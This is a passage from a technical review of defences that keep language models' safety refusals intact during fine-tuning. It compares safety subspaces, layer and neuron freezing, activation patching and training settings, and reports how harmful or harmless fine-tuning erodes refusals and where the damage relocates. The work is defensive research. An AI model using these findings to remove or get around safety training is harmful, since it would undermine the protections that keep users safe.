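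Ponkshe and colleagues tested that too, on math problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. They report that removing the leading alignment directions lowered math accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. The caption of the accompanying table describes keeping the directions, although the text describes removing them. The fraction in the table only makes sense as the share kept, because the scores rise toward those of the fully fine-tuned model as the fraction grows.

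Read that way, the table shows no advantage for the alignment directions on the mixed data. With half of the directions kept on Llama-2-7B, math accuracy was 0.25 for the alignment half and 0.25–0.26 for the random halves. Harmfulness was 2.15 for the alignment half and 2.09–2.15 for the random halves. On the same model, all three subspaces scored 1.91 on harmfulness with a quarter of the directions kept and 2.38 with three-quarters. Exact ties between unrelated subspaces are odd, so differences in the second decimal probably don't mean much.

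These experiments are also relevant to the random-subspace question from the projection test. Keeping 1% of the directions leaves about 10% of an update's size, which is within the range that Lee and colleagues' projection left. At that size, both random subspaces did at least as well as the alignment subspace in the models that Ponkshe and colleagues trained on harmful data alone, bringing harmfulness to within 0.04 of the original model's score, compared with 0.09 for the alignment subspace. The models also kept almost none of what they had learned about math, so every subspace mostly undoes the fine-tuning at this setting.

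### Overlap between useful, harmful and safety updates

A safety subspace might exist outside the leading alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the dominant directions of different updates directly. For each update they took the smallest set of directions that holds a chosen share of its squared size, and scored two such sets as

overlap = ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / min(kᵥ, k_w),

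where the columns of Qᵥ and Q_w are the two sets of directions and kᵥ and k_w are their numbers. The score is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 when one contains the other. For random sets it is about max(kᵥ, k_w)/d, where d is the number of dimensions.

Safety training and harmful fine-tuning push refusals in opposite directions, so a shared safety subspace should make their updates overlap. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the pair with the strongest overlap. In the aligned models in the main comparison, the strongest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates, while in models the researchers had tuned only on safe answers, it was between the useful and safety updates.

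This is weaker evidence than the equal-size projections. The useful and harmful fine-tunes started from the same model and used the same training recipe, which could make their updates similar regardless of the data. The score also covers only the directions that hold most of an update, so it could miss a small component that matters a lot for refusals.

The safety-only tuning was supposed to isolate safety from the rest of alignment, but the resulting Llama models still scored 3.41 and 3.54 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 2.80 and 1.74 for Meta's aligned versions. A subspace taken from these models may therefore reflect little safety training. Ponkshe and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the weight analysis on a Llama-3.2-1B model that they trained with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, and they found the same patterns.

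Other checks support their interpretation. They projected ten layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time, and none separated safety from learning. On the two smaller Qwen models, scores on the MMLU exam stayed within about one point at every projection setting, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed between 3% and 6%, so neither general damage nor indiscriminate refusal explains the harmfulness scores.

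### What "not linearly distinct" leaves open

Ponkshe and colleagues claim in their title that safety subspaces are "not linearly distinct". The claim covers linear subspaces, mostly those built from the leading directions of a weight difference. It doesn't rule out a scattered set of weights or neurons, and the team lists nonlinear structure as a limitation of its work.

Ponkshe and colleagues also accept that researchers can find directions in one fixed model's activations and use them to switch refusals on or off. They deny only that this shows there is a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training.

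*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes how both could be true. In its theory, alignment is sensitive to changes along a small set of directions in weight space, and fine-tuning on an unrelated task starts out almost perpendicular to them. But the loss surface is curved, so training can bend toward those directions later. A subspace computed before fine-tuning may therefore be correct at the first step and out of date by the last. A fixed projection would then fail whether or not the original subspace was specific to safety. Recomputing the subspace during training would test this.

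A protection may also reduce harmful answers without isolating what carries the safety behavior. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses a projector meant to stop updates from shifting the model's activations on harmful prompts. On Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned for school math, the share of harmful answers was 3.6% with the projector and 52.0% without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 28.0% and 28.6%, so reduced learning can't explain the difference in harmful answers. A smaller weight change could still explain it, because turning the projector off changes both the direction and the size of the update.

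*AsFT* (2025) comes closer to testing whether direction matters. It penalizes weight changes that point away from the direction of alignment, and a stronger penalty reduced harm without much loss of accuracy. The same kind of penalty applied to a different direction left harm high at every strength. The comparison isolates direction only if both penalties shrink the total weight change by about the same amount. A penalty shrinks it very little if it covers directions in which fine-tuning would barely have moved the weights anyway.

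### Learning rates, averaging and distance penalties

If much of a protection's benefit comes from making the weight change smaller, simpler methods might provide that benefit without locating the parameters to protect. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a harmless dataset. They measured the ASR on AdvBench, the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10, and how well the model handled harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

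| Training method | ASR | Answer quality | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 16.0% | 4.46 | 80.5 |
| Distance penalty | 14.4% | 3.81 | – |
| Gradient clipping | 9.6% | – | 73.3 |
| Tuned learning rate, batch size and similar settings | 4.6% | 4.89 | 74.8 |
| LoRA | 3.7% | – | 73.3 |
| Weight averaging | 2.5–2.7% | 4.33 | 80.0 |

Better training settings removed more than two-thirds of the harm and improved the answers, without using safety data or locating a region to protect. The tuned model did somewhat worse on harmless prompts, so part of its lower ASR may come from general caution. On Alpaca, tuning lowered the ASR from 18.5% to 8.1%, but answer quality also fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

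A lower learning rate alone reduced the ASR from 15.6% to 8.6% at similar or better quality, with more passes over the data to make up for slower learning. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) likewise found that harm rose with the learning rate until it leveled off above 0.00005, and suggests a lower rate as a simple precaution.

The distance penalty, which adds a term to the loss that grows with the squared distance from the original weights, did worse. On Alpaca, it left the ASR unchanged and lowered answer quality. This result covers only one penalty strength, and a stronger or weaker penalty might have done better.

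Weight averaging did best, but the reason is unclear. Kim and colleagues present it as a way to retain the original model. They update a running average of the weights, θ̄ₜ = η · θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) · θₜ, where θₜ is the model at step t. By this formula, with η = 0.25, the average stays close to the latest weights, and the original weights' share of it after ten steps is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. The method's success must therefore come from something other than lastingly keeping the weights close to the original model.

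Kim and colleagues also mixed the original weights, θ₀, back into the finished model. This is much easier to interpret because it only shrinks the update. If a fraction w of the mixture comes from the original, the result is θ₀ + (1 − w)D. With w = 0.5, which halves the update, the ASR seems to have fallen below 3% while answer quality stayed relatively steady. In Lee and colleagues' test, by contrast, a cut of more than 80% restored only some refusals. The obvious difference is that Kim and colleagues trained on harmless data.

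Adding random noise to the original weights gave a similar result. Safety collapsed at a noise level where answer quality was falling only slowly. Kim and colleagues also found that models farther from the original tended to have a higher ASR. The loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning therefore looks largely like a side effect that grows with the size of the weight change.

### The limits of staying close

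Harmful data are different because the model can lower the loss only by giving harmful answers. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance from the aligned weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier labeled harmful rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88.

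For comparison, unpenalized training on a harmless sentiment task moved the model a distance of more than 2. The harmful model was therefore less than half as far from the original, and nearly all of its harm appeared while its distance stayed the same. Limiting the distance slowed the damage at first, but training still produced a harmful model within the limit. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they penalized changes in activations instead. Harm rose from 12% to 59% between steps 120 and 480 with almost no further drift.

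In another experiment, Lu and colleagues tried to make the direction of the weight change irrelevant by using rank-1 LoRA, fixing the vector A at random values and training only B. All eight random choices of A produced a model that gave harmful answers more than 65% of the time, and the eight updates were almost perpendicular to each other. Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in weight space.

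That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The similarity of two such updates is the similarity of their A vectors times the similarity of their B vectors. Two random A vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so the updates would be too, even if training had found the same B every time. A determines which inputs trigger the change, and B determines how the output changes. Projections like those in Safe LoRA and in the work of Ponkshe and colleagues act on the output side. If the eight B vectors were similar, one projection might block all of them. Comparing the B vectors would show whether they are similar.

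### Comparing methods at equal utility

None of these experiments compares a plain method with a localized protection at the same task accuracy. Lu and colleagues include Lisa, which limits how far the weights move while alternating between the customer's data and safety examples, but they don't compare it with a method that protects a located region. Averaged over four tasks with 10% harmful data, Lisa lowered the share of harmful answers on Llama-3.1-8B from 70.7% to 52.5%, and task performance fell from 78.1 to 73.5.

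*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) includes both kinds of method in one table for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. SaLoRA, a localized method like Safe LoRA, is designed to keep updates perpendicular to directions linked to safety.

| Method | Harm, sentiment task | Accuracy | Harm, school math | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model before fine-tuning | 0.350 | 0.940 | 0.350 | 0.170 |
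| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.546 | 0.973 | 0.637 | 0.633 |
| Lisa | 0.489 | 0.968 | 0.532 | 0.290 |
| SaLoRA | 0.540 | 0.975 | 0.656 | 0.655 |
| Safe LoRA | 0.363 | 0.952 | 0.358 | 0.135 |

Safe LoRA has by far the least harm, but on school math both its harm and its accuracy are close to those of the model before fine-tuning. It removed what the model learned along with the damage, as strongly shrinking the weight change would. SaLoRA kept the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, but also all of the harm. Lisa falls between them on both measures, so the table doesn't show which method would be safest at a given accuracy.

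A fair comparison needs a curve of refusals against task accuracy for each method. The curve for shrinkage takes little compute. The experimenter takes one ordinary fine-tuned model, multiplies its update by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and tests each version without further training. The experimenter then compares refusals between the protected model and the version that matches its accuracy. Any advantage the protected model still has can't come from having learned less. For protections that act during training, a sweep over learning rates would serve the same purpose, though each point would require a separate training run.

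## Checking whether safety still depends on the same region after fine-tuning

Most of the tests described so far use a region located in the original model. Fine-tuning can change which part of the model determines whether it refuses, even if a protection keeps the located region unchanged.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the weights in the region change? | Compare them before and after fine-tuning |
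| Does the locating method still pick the same region? | Run it again on the fine-tuned model and measure the overlap |
| Do refusals still depend on the region? | Remove or replace that part of the fine-tuned model and count refusals |

Freezing a region guarantees only that its weights stay the same, and a model can come to refuse less even when none of its weights change. *RefusalGuard* tests ReFT, a training method that leaves all of the model's weights unchanged and instead trains small modules that edit its activations. Ten synthetic harmful examples were enough to raise the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B with ReFT, as they were with LoRA.

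Measuring weight changes can also mislead when nothing is frozen, because a check along one direction can miss movement along others. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracks how far the weights of Qwen3-8B moved while it trained on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. Movement along a direction associated with safety stayed near zero, while movement along two directions associated with danger grew steadily.

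Running the locating method again has a different weakness. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples and trained separate probes on each model before and after fine-tuning. In the late layers, the probes' AUROC stayed above 0.97, although the fine-tuned models' ASR was 97–98%. A locating method that relies on such probes could therefore still identify a safety region in a model that refuses almost no harmful requests. As Tian and colleagues point out, the later probes also can't show that the original mechanism survived, because they may use different information from the earlier ones.

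Experimenters have to intervene in the fine-tuned model to find out what refusals depend on. If the model still refuses, they can repeat the ablation. If it no longer refuses, there are no refusals left to remove, so they can instead restore part of the original model's computation and check whether refusals return.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching replaces some of one model's activations with those of another while it answers a prompt. Lee and colleagues use a thorough version:

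1. They give the original and the fine-tuned model the same harmful prompt.
2. At one layer, they save the original model's output for every token of the prompt.
3. They put these activations in place of the fine-tuned model's own output at that layer, and its later layers continue from there.
4. They add the token that the patched model produces to the text of both models and repeat the replacement for that token, until the answer is complete.
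5. They count refusals over many prompts, then repeat the procedure at another layer.

Because the replacement covers every token, patching at a given layer has the same effect as undoing the fine-tuning in every layer up to and including that one, while leaving the layers above it fine-tuned.

Lee and colleagues compare each result with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the fine-tuned model's refusal rate without a patch, and the ceiling is its refusal rate after patching at the last layer, which essentially restores the original model's answers. The transition depth is the shallowest tested layer where patching raises the refusal rate to at least half the ceiling.

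On Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 31, the refusal rate rose sharply between patching at layer 12 and patching at layer 15. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it was 0–5% with patching at layer 12, 77–91% at layer 15, and at least 90% at layer 18. The transition depth was therefore 15. Undoing the changes up to that layer restored most refusals, even though the 16 layers above it kept their changes.

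The transition depth shows where fine-tuning damaged the model, which may not be where the original model produces refusals. Lee and colleagues used ablation on four original models to find the last layer that contributes to the refusal direction. That layer was above the transition depth in two models and below it in the other two.

### Two controls

The procedure for replacing activations might itself change the answers. To check this, Lee and colleagues included a no-op control, which replaces a model's activations with its own and should leave the refusal rate unchanged. They excluded runs in which a control failed.

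Inserting unfamiliar activations might also disrupt a harmful answer and produce a generic refusal, whatever information the activations contain. To test for this, Lee and colleagues also inserted the original model's activations from a different prompt. The table shows the resulting refusal rates on Llama-3.1-8B after 100 harmful examples.

| Source of the activations | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
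|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same harmful prompt | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful prompt | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
| A harmless prompt | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

Activations from harmless prompts restored almost no refusals, so the disruption alone can't explain the recovery. Activations from another harmful prompt worked about half as well in the middle layers and just as well at layer 27. By that depth, the activations probably represent a decision to refuse that no longer depends much on the particular request.

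### Freezing more and more of Llama

The key experiment froze successively larger parts of Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the training on 100 harmful examples, and measured the transition depth again, with three runs for each setting.

| Layers frozen | Transition depth |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29–30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

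Freezing the first six layers didn't move the transition at all. Once the frozen part covered layer 15, the transition jumped to layers 27–28.

With layers 0–17 frozen, the original and fine-tuned models are identical up to layer 17, so patching there changes nothing. Fine-tuning still removed the refusals, so the transition had to move up to at least layer 18. The main finding is how far it moved. Patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusals, so undoing the changes in half of the 14 trainable layers was not enough.

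The comparison also explains why freezing the lower layers didn't protect refusals, even though patching those layers had restored them. With nothing frozen, fine-tuning changed layers 18–31 too, but the model still refused once patching had restored the lower layers. When fine-tuning could change only layers 18–31, its changes there did prevent refusals. Patching measures the damage from one fine-tuning run, and a run with different restrictions can cause different damage.

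The result doesn't depend on setting the cutoff at half the ceiling. When the cutoff was a quarter or three-quarters of the ceiling, the transition stayed at 15 with nothing frozen and at 27–28 with layers 0–17 frozen.

It is also well outside the variation between runs. In a separate set of Llama runs with nothing frozen, the transition depth averaged 17, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 layers. The depth also depends on the dose, averaging 12 after only five harmful examples. Experimenters should therefore compare frozen and unfrozen models at the same dose.

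### Smaller shifts on five other models

Lee and colleagues tested one frozen region on each of the other models.

| Model | Layers frozen | Transition, nothing frozen | Transition, region frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 | 15, 15, 15 | 17, 17, 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 | 15, 15, 18 | 18, 18, 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 | 19, 19, 19 | 23, 22, 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 | 31, 31, 31 | 35, 36, 37–40 |
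| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 | 36, 40, 40 | 43, 43, 43 |

These shifts are much weaker evidence of relocation. On Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, the transition moved to the second layer above the frozen region, which is almost as close as it could be. In one OLMo-2-7B run with nothing frozen, the transition was already at layer 18. The unfrozen measurements also covered only every third layer on the smaller models and every fourth or fifth on the larger ones, so a reading of 15 on Tulu could mean any layer from 13 to 15. Unequal training length further weakens the Yi comparison, since two of the three unfrozen models trained for five passes and all the frozen ones for three.

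The safest interpretation is that fine-tuning caused damage in nearby layers when it couldn't change the lower ones. Qwen's transition moved somewhat farther, but only Llama's moved ten layers past the boundary. Lee and colleagues are appropriately cautious in basing their claim of relocation on the Llama experiment.

### Patching in the other direction

If the damage has moved to the upper layers, inserting the fine-tuned model's activations from those layers into the original model should stop it from refusing. Lee and colleagues tried this with the Llama models whose layers 0–17 had been frozen. Inserting activations from layer 28, 30 or 31 lowered the refusal rate from 93–95% to zero. Activations from layer 12 made no difference, as expected for a frozen layer.

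They also inserted activations from a model fine-tuned with the same settings on harmless data. The original model still refused 70–85% of harmful prompts, so mixing activations from two models lowers the refusal rate somewhat, but far too little to explain a drop to zero.

On Tulu, the damage built up over several layers. With layers 0–15 frozen, the refusal rate was 88–90% after inserting activations from layer 16, 28–47% from layer 17 and 12–25% from layer 18. This agrees well with the transition at layer 17.

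The reverse test on Llama skips from layer 12 to layer 28, so it confirms that the damage is complete by layer 28 but not that it begins near there. Patching the fine-tuned model at layer 24 did not restore refusals, so the changes above that layer are enough to prevent them. The changes in layers 18–24 might be enough too. Inserting the fine-tuned activations from layer 24 into the original model would show whether they are. If they are, the damage would extend over most of the trainable layers.

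The Llama experiment also froze layers only from the bottom up, so the number of frozen layers grew as the boundary moved up. Freezing layers 0–11 and 16–21 would separate the two effects, because it also freezes 18 layers but leaves layers 12–15 trainable. If the transition then stayed near layer 15, the number of frozen layers couldn't explain the jump.

All the fine-tuning was supervised and used at most 100 examples of harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. A different harmful dataset, more examples or reinforcement learning might move the transition differently.

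### Fragile late layers after harmless training

Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples and traced the damage to the model's last layers. They measured sharpness, which is how strongly the log-probability of a response reacts to the most influential small change in a module's weights. In the final layer's MLP output matrix, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with about 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. It fell in the middle layers.

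Sharpness measures fragility at the current weights, not how far the weights moved or which layers produce refusals. Losing refusals may also have caused part of the rise in sharpness, because the gradient of a refusal's log-probability tends to be larger when the model assigns that refusal a low probability. This makes the cause of the rise less certain, though it wouldn't fully explain why sharpness rose only in the last layers.

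Guo and colleagues also used activation patching on a version of Llama with extra safety training. They replaced the activations only at the position where the answer begins and measured the margin between the model's scores for the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliant token. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin, and they conclude that this layer is the main cause of the change in behavior.

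The 96.9% is poor evidence for that conclusion. After the final layer, the model only normalizes the activations and applies its output matrix, so patching there would restore nearly the whole margin wherever the damage was. The effect of patching earlier layers is more informative. It grew with depth, which fits damage in the late layers. However, the layers after the patch could still use fine-tuned activations from the rest of the prompt, so the recovery would appear at later layers even if most of the damage were in earlier ones.

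The late layers that Guo and colleagues found therefore don't clearly contradict the transition at layer 15 that Lee and colleagues found by patching every token. The training also differed, since Guo and colleagues used full fine-tuning on harmless data and Lee and colleagues used LoRA on harmful data. Patching every token in the models fine-tuned on Alpaca would allow a more direct comparison.

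Measuring only the first token can also overstate how much safety has returned, because many answers may still be harmful even if the initial margin fully recovers. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful code, the probability of starting with a refusal was still at least 90% for 32 harmful requests, but the model went on to write harmful content for 22 of them.

### Drift in refusal subspaces

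Some researchers track a subspace of the activations, and *RefusalGuard* describes two ways to do this. They can keep the subspace from the original model and measure how strongly harmful prompts still activate it in the fine-tuned model, or they can estimate a new subspace from the fine-tuned model and compare it with the original.

For the comparison, let the columns of B₀ and Bₜ be k perpendicular unit directions from the original and the fine-tuned model. The drift is

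Drift = 1 − (1/k) · ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These values are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. Drift is 0 if the subspaces are identical and 1 if they are perpendicular. For example, if two planes share one direction and their other directions are 60 degrees apart, the cosines are 1 and 0.5 and the drift is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25.

During fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B's drift and ASR both rose, and harmful prompts activated the original subspace less strongly. *RefusalGuard* describes these geometric changes as tightly coupled to the loss of safety, but almost any quantity that grows during training will track a rising ASR. A stronger test would compare this drift with that of a model that trained equally long and kept its refusals.

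A small subspace may also miss much of what matters for safety. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues put back only the strongest direction of the difference between the original and fine-tuned activations. On OLMo-2-13B, this restored at least 89% of the refusals that the full patch restored. On Llama and Yi, it restored at most 39%, and sometimes none.

Safety can fail even when a model still separates harmful from harmless prompts. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems, on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. One of them, WildGuard, refused seven of 20 harmful prompts before fine-tuning and one afterward, while its separation score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. They suggest that fine-tuning damaged how the model uses the subspace to make decisions, though the behavioral evidence is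 thin because they tested so few prompts.

The refusal rate of another guard model, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to zero, and the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts also fell to zero. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of its safety geometry. All of its answers also became ambiguous, neither refusing nor giving harmful help. A distance of zero suggests that the whole model broke, so this case provides little evidence about safety in particular.

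*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also predicts that the weight directions that safety is sensitive to rotate during training. Measuring drift in activations doesn't test this directly, because the prediction is about directions in weight space.

### Locating neurons again during training

If safety stops depending on the protected region during fine-tuning, a protection method could search for the new one at regular intervals. *NeuronGuard*, by Gao and colleagues, does this every 200 steps. Each search trains new classifiers on the activations and selects the 5% of neurons in each layer with the highest classifier weights. Training then continues with those neurons switched off. When refusals come to depend on other neurons, the next search can find those too.

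The defense was weaker with a fixed list, but that list came from another locating method. Gao and colleagues also tried different intervals between searches and found that the defense stayed robust over a wide range. This suggests that the list doesn't go out of date quickly, so the different locating method may explain more of the gap than the list's age does. Testing a fixed list from their own classifiers would separate the two explanations.

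Dashtbani and Dmitrienko located the neurons only once and report that this was enough to resist attacks that remove safety neurons, but resistance depended on the attack. When they used another locating method, NeuroStrike, to choose which neurons to remove, harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.03 on Llama-3-8B and 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B. It was 0.37 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.44 on Qwen-3-4B, about half the original models' scores of 0.79 and 0.89.

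Even with these findings, the neurons need to be located again. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko show that the original list is good enough to guide this kind of training. But the training is meant to make refusals depend on other neurons, so if it works, the original list no longer describes where refusals come from. Gao and colleagues also train the model on an ordinary task, which is another reason the neurons may change.

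Behrouzi and colleagues locate safety neurons in a base model and propose training the same neurons to restore safety in versions that other people have fine-tuned. This could work even if refusals no longer depend on those neurons, but the list of neurons would then be much less suitable for deciding what to freeze.

### A practical procedure

Before fine-tuning, experimenters should repeat the localization on the original model with different seeds and resampled prompts. The overlap between the resulting regions shows how much disagreement to expect from noise. The neurons that Behrouzi and colleagues located had an average IoU of 0.77 between random seeds. With that method, an IoU of 0.75 between the regions before and after fine-tuning would therefore not indicate a shift, but 0.45 probably would. If the regions are equally large, they share 87% of their neurons at an IoU of 0.77 and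 62% at 0.45.

The experimenter should locate the region again at the end of fine-tuning and at the first checkpoint where refusals clearly fall. If the protection method keeps using the region during training, the experimenter should also locate it at regular intervals before training ends. Two hundred steps is a reasonable interval to try first, but the right one depends on the learning rate and the data. The interval can be longer if the regions found at neighboring checkpoints overlap as much as those found by repeating the localization on a single checkpoint.

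Wanda's scores depend partly on the size of each weight, which fine-tuning usually changes only slightly. The method may therefore keep choosing the same large weights, and overlap may stay high, whatever happens to refusals. To check for this, Wanda can also be run on harmless prompts before and after fine-tuning. If the overlap is equally high for those prompts, the safety region's stability is weak evidence that safety still depends on it.

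Researchers should also repeat the localization on models fine-tuned with nothing frozen and on models fine-tuned with a matched control region frozen. If the region shifts equally in all three conditions, fine-tuning itself caused the shift. If it shifts mainly when the located region is frozen, freezing may have shifted the change to other parameters.

If the fine-tuned model still refuses, the experimenter next tests dependence by removing the old region, the new region and several random ones, each from a fresh copy. If it rarely refuses, patching is the better test. A shift of three or four layers in transition depth can come from differences between runs or from the spacing of the tested layers, so confirming it takes more runs and a test at every layer in between.

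| Located region after fine-tuning | Behavior of the fine-tuned model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | It refuses, and removing the region ends the refusals | Refusals still depend on the region |
| Same, with unchanged weights | It rarely refuses | Changes elsewhere override the region |
| Different | It refuses, and only removing the new region ends the refusals | Refusals have relocated |
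| Different | It refuses, and removing the old region still ends the refusals | The locating method is noisy, or refusals need both regions |
| Different | It rarely refuses | Unclear without patching |

If removing either region alone changes nothing, the experimenter should also remove both together, in case one is a backup for the other.

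## Which published protection methods have passed these tests

The nine methods below protect layers, neurons, single weights or subspaces. They are a selection of well-known and recent methods, not a random sample, so the share of them that pass a test does not estimate the share across the field.

The gains from these methods are hard to compare because researchers typically test a repair method on their own fine-tuned model, with their own judge and baselines (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*). Even unprotected training gives different results. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.8% accuracy after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the GSM8K school math problems, while *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026)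 reports 41.2% for the same model and dataset.

Five of the nine have come up already: SPPFT, NLSR, Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and AsFT. The other four are:

- SN-Tune, by Zhao and colleagues (2025), which Kim, Won and colleagues describe as freezing safety-critical neurons.
- The neuron freezing that Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose.
- WSR-Tune, by Kim, Won and colleagues, which rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates and freezes some of the resulting numbers.
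- CWAC, by Peng and colleagues, which restricts changes in both weights and activations.

The table's harm figures for SPPFT and CWAC are the share of answers that Peng and colleagues found unsafe, averaged over three tasks. The other figures are attack success rates (ASRs) that Kim, Won and colleagues measured after training on school math. All figures are for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Method | Region and protection | Harm without → with it | Other region or direction | Equal-sized change | Region removed | Localization repeated |
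|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPFT | Middle layers, frozen | 52.5% → 24.5% | No clear advantage in a retest | – | Scaled, not removed | Rough depth stable, upper boundary not |
| SN-Tune | Neurons, frozen | 20.8% → 27.2% | – | – | – | – |
| Li and Kim | Neurons, frozen | Authors report retained safety | – | – | Yes, with comparisons | – |
| NLSR | LoRA entries, repaired after training | – | – | – | – | IoU 0.01–0.45 |
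| Safe LoRA | Alignment difference, update projected | 25.9% → 8.3% | Random directions did better in a retest | Part of the gain survived a retest | – | Uses no prompts |
| SaLoRA | Safety directions, update kept perpendicular | 25.9% → 30.8% | – | – | – | – |
| AsFT | Alignment direction, other changes penalized | 25.9% → 5.3% | Gain survived | – | – | Uses no prompts |
| WSR-Tune | Coefficients in new coordinates, frozen | 20.8% → 6.9% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Safety similar with other data, overlap not reported |
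| CWAC | Weight directions and activation features, restricted | 52.5% → 10.8% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

"Not reported" means that neither the paper nor its appendix includes such a test. A dash means only that this count includes no result, and the original authors may have run the test.

Two of the methods made the model less safe when Kim, Won and colleagues ran them. On Llama-3.1-8B, SN-Tune raised the ASR from 9.3% to 54.4%. Freezing at most 1% of the parameters is unlikely to cause that increase by itself, so some other difference in the setup is probably responsible. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well SN-Tune works as intended.

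The low-rank methods show the familiar trade-off between task accuracy and safety. SaLoRA had the highest accuracy on the math problems (38.7%), followed by ordinary LoRA (36.2%), Safe LoRA (31.1%) and AsFT (19.7%), and their order from most to least harmful was the same. AsFT's low ASR in this run may therefore come mostly from learning less.

### Why SPPFT did better in its original tests

Li, Yao and colleagues introduced SPPFT in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). They report that freezing the safety layers they located in the middle of the model preserved much more safety than full fine-tuning, with similar task performance and less computation.

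The earlier tests trained on either ordinary instructions or backdoor data, according to Lee and colleagues. Their retest used directly harmful questions and answers, and found no clear advantage over freezing an equally wide band of layers elsewhere. The two results don't contradict each other. Training on ordinary instructions never rewards a harmful answer, so the loss of refusals is a side effect, and freezing some of the layers may be enough to reduce it. Backdoor data train a model to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt, and the model can learn that rule while still refusing when there is no trigger. Training on purely harmful data directly rewards the loss of refusals, and can bring it about by changing any layer that isn't frozen.

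Peng and colleagues got results that fall between these cases. They mixed harmful examples into a sentiment task, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without SPPFT, and measured the share of unsafe answers.

| Harmful share of the data | No protection | SPPFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.7% | 40.9% | 31.8 points |
| 10% | 78.9% | 45.8% | 33.1 points |
| 20% | 74.9% | 57.6% | 17.3 points |
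| 50% | 82.0% | 64.9% | 17.1 points |

The benefit roughly halves as the data become more harmful, which this explanation predicts. SPPFT lowered accuracy by at most six points here, so reduced learning can't explain much of the benefit. The result on school math, which has no harmful data, is harder to interpret because SPPFT cut unsafe answers from 52.2% to 25.6% but also cut accuracy from 70.8% to 38.3%.

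Peng and colleagues don't test freezing other layers, so none of these gains can be credited to the choice of layers. The retest with harmful data can't settle the original claim either, because SPPFT had so little effect there that there was hardly any gain to explain. The missing experiment is to fine-tune on ordinary instructions, once with the published layers frozen and once with each of several other bands of the same width frozen.

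### A removal test with an easy comparison

Li and Kim disagree with Wei and colleagues, reporting that freezing certain safety-critical neurons does preserve safety during fine-tuning. They argue that the neuron is the right unit to look at. They score each neuron twice, once on safety prompts and once on utility prompts, by multiplying how much its activation varies over the prompts by the squared size of its outgoing weights. Neurons with a much higher safety score are "safety critical", those with a much higher utility score are "utility critical", and those with the lowest combined score are "redundant".

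They then removed each group in turn. The ASRs below are for harmful prompts without a system prompt, and utility is average accuracy on ordinary tests.

| Removed | Llama-2-7B-Chat: ASR | Utility | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 58.3% | 29% | 61.2% |
| Safety-critical units (1.3–1.4%) | 84% | 56.9% | 93% | 57.6% |
| Redundant units (6.6–14.8%) | 19% | 55.5% | 24% | 60.8% |
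| Utility-critical units (6.8–13.3%) | 48% | 42.7% | 24% | 44.4% |

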